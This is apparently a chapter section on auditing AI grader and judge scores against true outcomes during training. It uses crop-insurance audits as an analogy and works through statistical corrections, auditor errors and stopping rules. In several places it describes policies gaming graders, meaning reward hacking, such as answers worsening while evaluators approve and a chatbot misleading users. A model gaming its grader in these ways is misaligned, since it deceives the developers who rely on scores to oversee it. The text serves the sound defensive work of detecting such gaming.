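The proof is far from a practical training method. With 100 requirements, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 left after allowing for imperfect training, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula gives about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. Even if the developer could measure every error perfectly, the proof would still require more than 900 rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but they report no experiments. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture's average, so some models in the mixture may violate a requirement badly.

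Existing experiments on ensembles offer only indirect evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results with more varied reward models, which supports using varied requirements. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* provides evidence against it, because its policy learned to satisfy several evaluators at once while its answers got worse. But those evaluators all judged the same thing, whereas the proposal calls for measures of different things.

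Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when a model that meets the training requirements will also meet new ones. All their guarantees also depend on how the developer chose the population of requirements. Code that meets a thousand requirements about date formats could still leak personal data. They suggest using an AI agent to write the requirements, but warn that the agent may have the same blind spots as the model in training.

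Near-duplicates also make the test on withheld requirements too easy. If the developer withholds 20 of 100 similar requirements at random, a model that has learned the other 80 will probably pass, just as a reward model does well on data that resembles its training data. A harder test would withhold a whole category, such as everything about privacy, or use requirements written by people who have not seen the training set.

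## Auditing scores against outcomes and deciding when to stop

After repairing a reward, a developer still has to compare scores with true outcomes repeatedly, to check that the repair worked and that it keeps working as the policy changes. Some insurers write such a comparison into the contract, as an audit that can override the index.

### A satellite index with a field audit

Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018), in *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*, designed such a contract for rice growers in north-eastern Tanzania. Satellites measure the vegetation in ten zones, and a formula uses the readings to estimate each zone's harvest. The formula explained 42% of the variation in harvests but did badly in the worst years. In four cases, a zone lost more than a quarter of its normal harvest, but the formula never estimated a loss above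 a fifth. This may be because a rice plant short of water stops producing grain while its leaves stay green.

The contract pays if the satellite shows a loss. If the satellite shows none, farmers can ask for an audit, in which someone cuts and measures samples of the crop. To discourage pointless requests, Flatnes and colleagues suggest that farmers pay for any audit that finds no larger loss than the satellite did, and that the insurer pay for the others. MRR's *Innovations in Index Insurance*, from a research programme at UC Davis, instead proposes letting farmers complain without fear of any penalty, but requiring a minimum number of complaints before an audit. In a version that UC Davis (2017) describes, farmers complain by text message, and the company must carry out an audit if more than 30% of them do.

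Audits raise the premium. If an audit costs 2% of the sum insured, or about a third of the basic premium, Flatnes and colleagues find it worth requesting only when the true loss exceeds the satellite's estimate by around 15% of a normal harvest. Auditing every small discrepancy can leave farmers worse off than having no audits. With the 15% threshold, their measure of design risk falls from 0.53 to 0.15, where 0 is a perfect index for the zone and 1 is no better than having no insurance. They estimate that 36% of farmers would benefit from the audited contract, compared with 27% for one based on the satellite alone and 16% for one based on measuring every harvest. These figures come from simulations that rely on what 323 farmers remembered of past harvests and assume that farmers know exactly how their zone has done.

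The audits correct only missed payouts. The satellite contract also overpaid 15% of the time, but nobody asks for an audit after an undeserved payout, and farmers pay for these errors through their premiums.

Complaints from an AI system's users have the same bias, since users see the bad outputs that passed but not the good ones that the grader rejected. During training, there are no users to complain, so the developer has to decide when to audit. The developer could audit wherever the score seems least reliable, as IRI (2023), a climate research institute at Columbia University, proposed for a weather index in Zambia. These audits are good for finding faults, but estimating the grader's overall error rate requires a random sample.

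### Pooling similar graders

One grader may have too few audited failures to show how reliable it is, just as one insurance contract can take decades to judge. Morsink and colleagues pooled 270 Indian contracts on the grounds that they were essentially one product, adjusted to each region's crops and average harvest. Pooling assumes that the contracts fail in similar ways and at similar rates.

AI developers can check that assumption. Suppose a developer has ten graders for ten kinds of task and audits 40 bad outputs from each. The graders' measured false-pass rates average 15%. Even if all ten had the same true rate, chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 9 points, the true rates must differ too, with a standard deviation of about √(9² − 5.6²) = 7 points. The pooled 15% is then a good estimate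 of the average but a poor one for any particular grader, and the developer should audit the worst-looking graders separately.

Pooling audits from different stages of training can hide the change that the developer is looking for, because a policy may fail in different ways late in training than it did early on.

### Correcting the average score

Once the developer has a random sample of audits, the simplest correction is to add the average difference between outcome and score in the audit to the average score. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula and its variance, which in the terms used here are

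corrected average = average score + average of (outcome − score) in the audit

variance = variance of score / number of scores + variance of (outcome − score) / number of audits

The variance formula assumes that the audited outputs are separate from the ones that only have scores.

Suppose the developer of the invented grader has 10,000 scores and audits another 400 outputs. Before training, the grader passes 63% of outputs, and the audit would find, on average, 24 false passes and 12 false fails. The audited pass rate would then be 3 points lower than the grader's (−12/400), so the corrected estimate is 60%. The variance of this estimate is 0.233/10,000 + 0.0891/400, which gives a standard error of 0.016. With the 400 audits alone, the standard error would be 0.024. To reach 0.016 without the scores, the developer would need to audit about 975 outputs.

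After training, 93% pass, and the average audit finds 104 false passes and 8 false fails. Subtracting 24 points corrects the estimate to 69%, but its standard error is now 0.024. The audits alone have a standard error of 0.023, so the developer would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the 10,000 scores.

This is because, when scores are plentiful, the first term of the variance almost disappears, leaving the variance from the audits alone multiplied by the relative residual variance. Training has raised the relative residual variance from 0.37 to 1.04. Above 1, adding the scores makes the estimate less precise, so the figure is itself a useful warning sign.

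The relative residual variance can also give a false alarm when nearly every output is good. If 98% of outputs are good, and the grader rejects 5% of the good ones and passes half of the bad ones, it is nearly 3, even though the policy is excellent. The developer should therefore read it together with the corrected average.

A tuned version of the method gives the scores only as much weight as they deserve:

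corrected average = average audited outcome + w × (average score − average score in the audit)

Setting w to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the scores. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the best w is the hedge ratio multiplied by the share of outputs without an audit. In the example, it falls from 0.79 before training to 0.42 after. With the best w, the standard error after training is 0.022, so the scores still help, but only as much as about 23 extra audits would.

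*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The invented grader beat that limit before training because it was right about 91% of outputs from a policy that was right only 60% of the time. Developers who test their strongest models rarely have a judge that much more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than the limit.

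### Correcting a judge for its error rates

An older method comes from medical screening. It uses the audit to estimate the judge's false-pass rate and Youden's index, J, then calculates

corrected average = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / J

For the invented grader before training, this is (0.63 − 0.15)/0.80 = 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this method because it stays correct when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

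Training changes those error rates. If a developer applied the old rates to the trained policy, the corrected score would be (0.93 − 0.15)/0.80 = 97.5%, which is further from the true 69% than the raw 93%. Rates measured again after training would give the right answer on average, but dividing by a J of 0.13 magnifies sampling error.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 63% | 93% |
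| True share of good outputs | 60% | 69% |
| Standard error, 400 audits alone | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Standard error, plain correction | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Standard error, tuned correction | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error, error-rate correction with new rates | 1.9 points | 9.6 points |

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 when the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Their example is unusually easy because the judge also passes 30% of all answers, which implies that almost none are right. If half were right, their formula would require about 640 labelled answers, split equally between right and wrong, whereas labelling a random sample and ignoring the judge would take about 380.

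Chen and colleagues compared the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the choices, with values of J between 0.14 and 0.46. The researchers drew a random 10% of the human choices as the audit, 1,000 times. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% interval from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true result. The tuned correction gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, which contained the true result about as often as they should. The error-rate correction gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which provide almost no information about a number between 0 and 1. But each audit had only 41 to 49 human choices, and an ordinary interval from those choices alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges evidently added very little.

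A judge's error rates can also depend on whose answers it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The tuned correction, with a separate audit for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Two checkpoints of one policy can differ in the same way, so each checkpoint that matters needs its own audit.

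A change to the judge's instructions can undo a correction. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the worked examples shown to the judge and kept the answers fixed. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal imbalance towards rejections had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects biases group by group, for example when a judge is overconfident about answers from its own model family. This helps when groups have opposite errors that an average correction would hide.

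### When the auditors are wrong

All of these corrections treat the audit as the truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge assuming that people either agree or can settle their disagreements. In practice, people often disagree. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. If every disagreement were an independent mistake, 80% agreement would mean that each person was wrong about 11% of the time, but some disagreements will reflect differences in taste.

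Audits by experts can be hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests AI models on business decisions, relies on expert evaluators and acknowledges that another group would produce different numbers. Newer models also become harder to add as the original experts become unavailable. In some audits, humans score only some of the cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. Agreement with the full set of labels is therefore mostly agreement between one model and another.

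Random mistakes by auditors matter less than mistakes that training can exploit. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, an audit that asked people's opinions before they learned what they had bought would have approved the chatbot that misled them.

Suppose the invented grader's auditors miss half of the 260 bad outputs that pass after training. They will report that 82% of outputs are good when the true figure is 69%, and the relative residual variance will appear to be 0.93 instead of 1.04. Auditing 10,000 outputs instead of 400 would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this bias.

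A developer can measure auditors' accuracy by secretly adding outputs of known quality, much as METR added old human patches to its review. If auditors catch 40 of 50 planted faults, their estimated miss rate is about 20%, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The planted faults should include some that earlier policies used to fool the grader, since ordinary bugs may be easier to spot. A second group can also recheck a random sample of the audit, either by taking more time or by running the code instead of reading the policy's explanation of it.

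### What to decide before training

A developer who sets the rules after seeing the audit will be tempted to choose ones that let training continue. The first rule sets the largest acceptable false-pass rate and the number of audits needed to test it. Before training, 400 random audits of the invented grader would include about 160 bad outputs. If 24 of them passed, the estimated rate would be 15%, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 19.6%, just under a maximum of 20%. If only a tenth of outputs were bad, 400 audits would include about 40 bad outputs, and the same estimated rate would have an upper limit of about 24%.

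The developer should also decide how often to audit. Audits can take place after a fixed number of training steps, but a rapid rise in the score or any change to the judge should prompt one sooner. More frequent audits increase the risk of false alarms. With a 5% risk at each of 20 audits, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the audits are independent. To keep the total risk below 5%, the developer should require a change of about 2.8 standard errors before raising an alarm. Suppose the average gap between score and outcome starts at 3 points, measured on 400 outputs, and widens to 13. Detecting that change about four times in five would require checking roughly 300 outputs at each audit.

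Extra audits of high scores and high-stakes requests make the sample unrepresentative, so the developer has to reweight it, as with the audit that covered too much coding. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs could cause serious harm. The developer audits all 100 and a random 300 of the others, and finds that scores are too high by an average of 50 points in the first group and 3 points in the second. The plain average over the 400 audits is almost 15 points, but the reweighted average is about 3.5. Chen and colleagues' general formula reweights by dividing each audited difference by the output's chance of selection.

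Finally, the developer needs to decide what each result will lead to. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
| The upper limit for false passes exceeds the agreed maximum | Pause training and return to the last checkpoint that met it |
| Relative residual variance is above 1 | Judge progress by audited outcomes and read the false passes |
| Many false passes have a cause that a new test could detect | Repair the grader, rescore old outputs and audit new ones |
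| Two repairs in a row bring no clear improvement | Stop training on this grader |
| Answers have leaked, or scores rise across several models while audited outcomes don't | Retire the benchmark |

The fourth rule resembles Chiu's advice that insurers try an audit rule and a second trigger, and abandon the contract if neither improves it. OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified partly because answers had leaked. A retired benchmark can still help check whether a new model has lost old abilities, as long as nobody treats a higher score as progress.

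The limits are a matter of judgement. A company that sells a tool for drafting emails can accept more false passes than one whose model changes medical records, but statistics can't determine how many more.

### Keeping the audit independent

Developers will want to use the audited outputs to improve the grader. Suppose a developer turns the 24 false passes into new tests. Rerunning the grader on the same 400 outputs will show no false passes, but the false-pass rate on new outputs may have fallen only from 15% to 12%. The developer can no longer use the old audit to measure the grader because they have fitted the grader to it.

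Training a reward model on the auditors' verdicts makes the audit part of the index, because the policy then learns whatever wins the auditors' approval, including their mistakes. The Tanzanian contract has the same limitation. Its field audit decides who gets paid, so evaluating the whole contract, including the audit, requires another source of harvest data.

A developer can split each audit at random into two parts, one for repairing the grader and one for measurement. The people repairing the grader should not see the measurement part. If they do, it becomes repair data, and the next measurement needs new outputs. If the auditors' verdicts also train the reward model, different auditors should do the measuring, preferably with a different method.

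Information can leak from an audit even when nobody trains on its results. If a bad policy has a 5% chance of passing, and the developer restarts training after every failure, the chance that at least one of ten bad policies passes is about 40%. The developer should therefore set a limit on restarts in advance, or re-audit the policy that finally passes, using new outputs.
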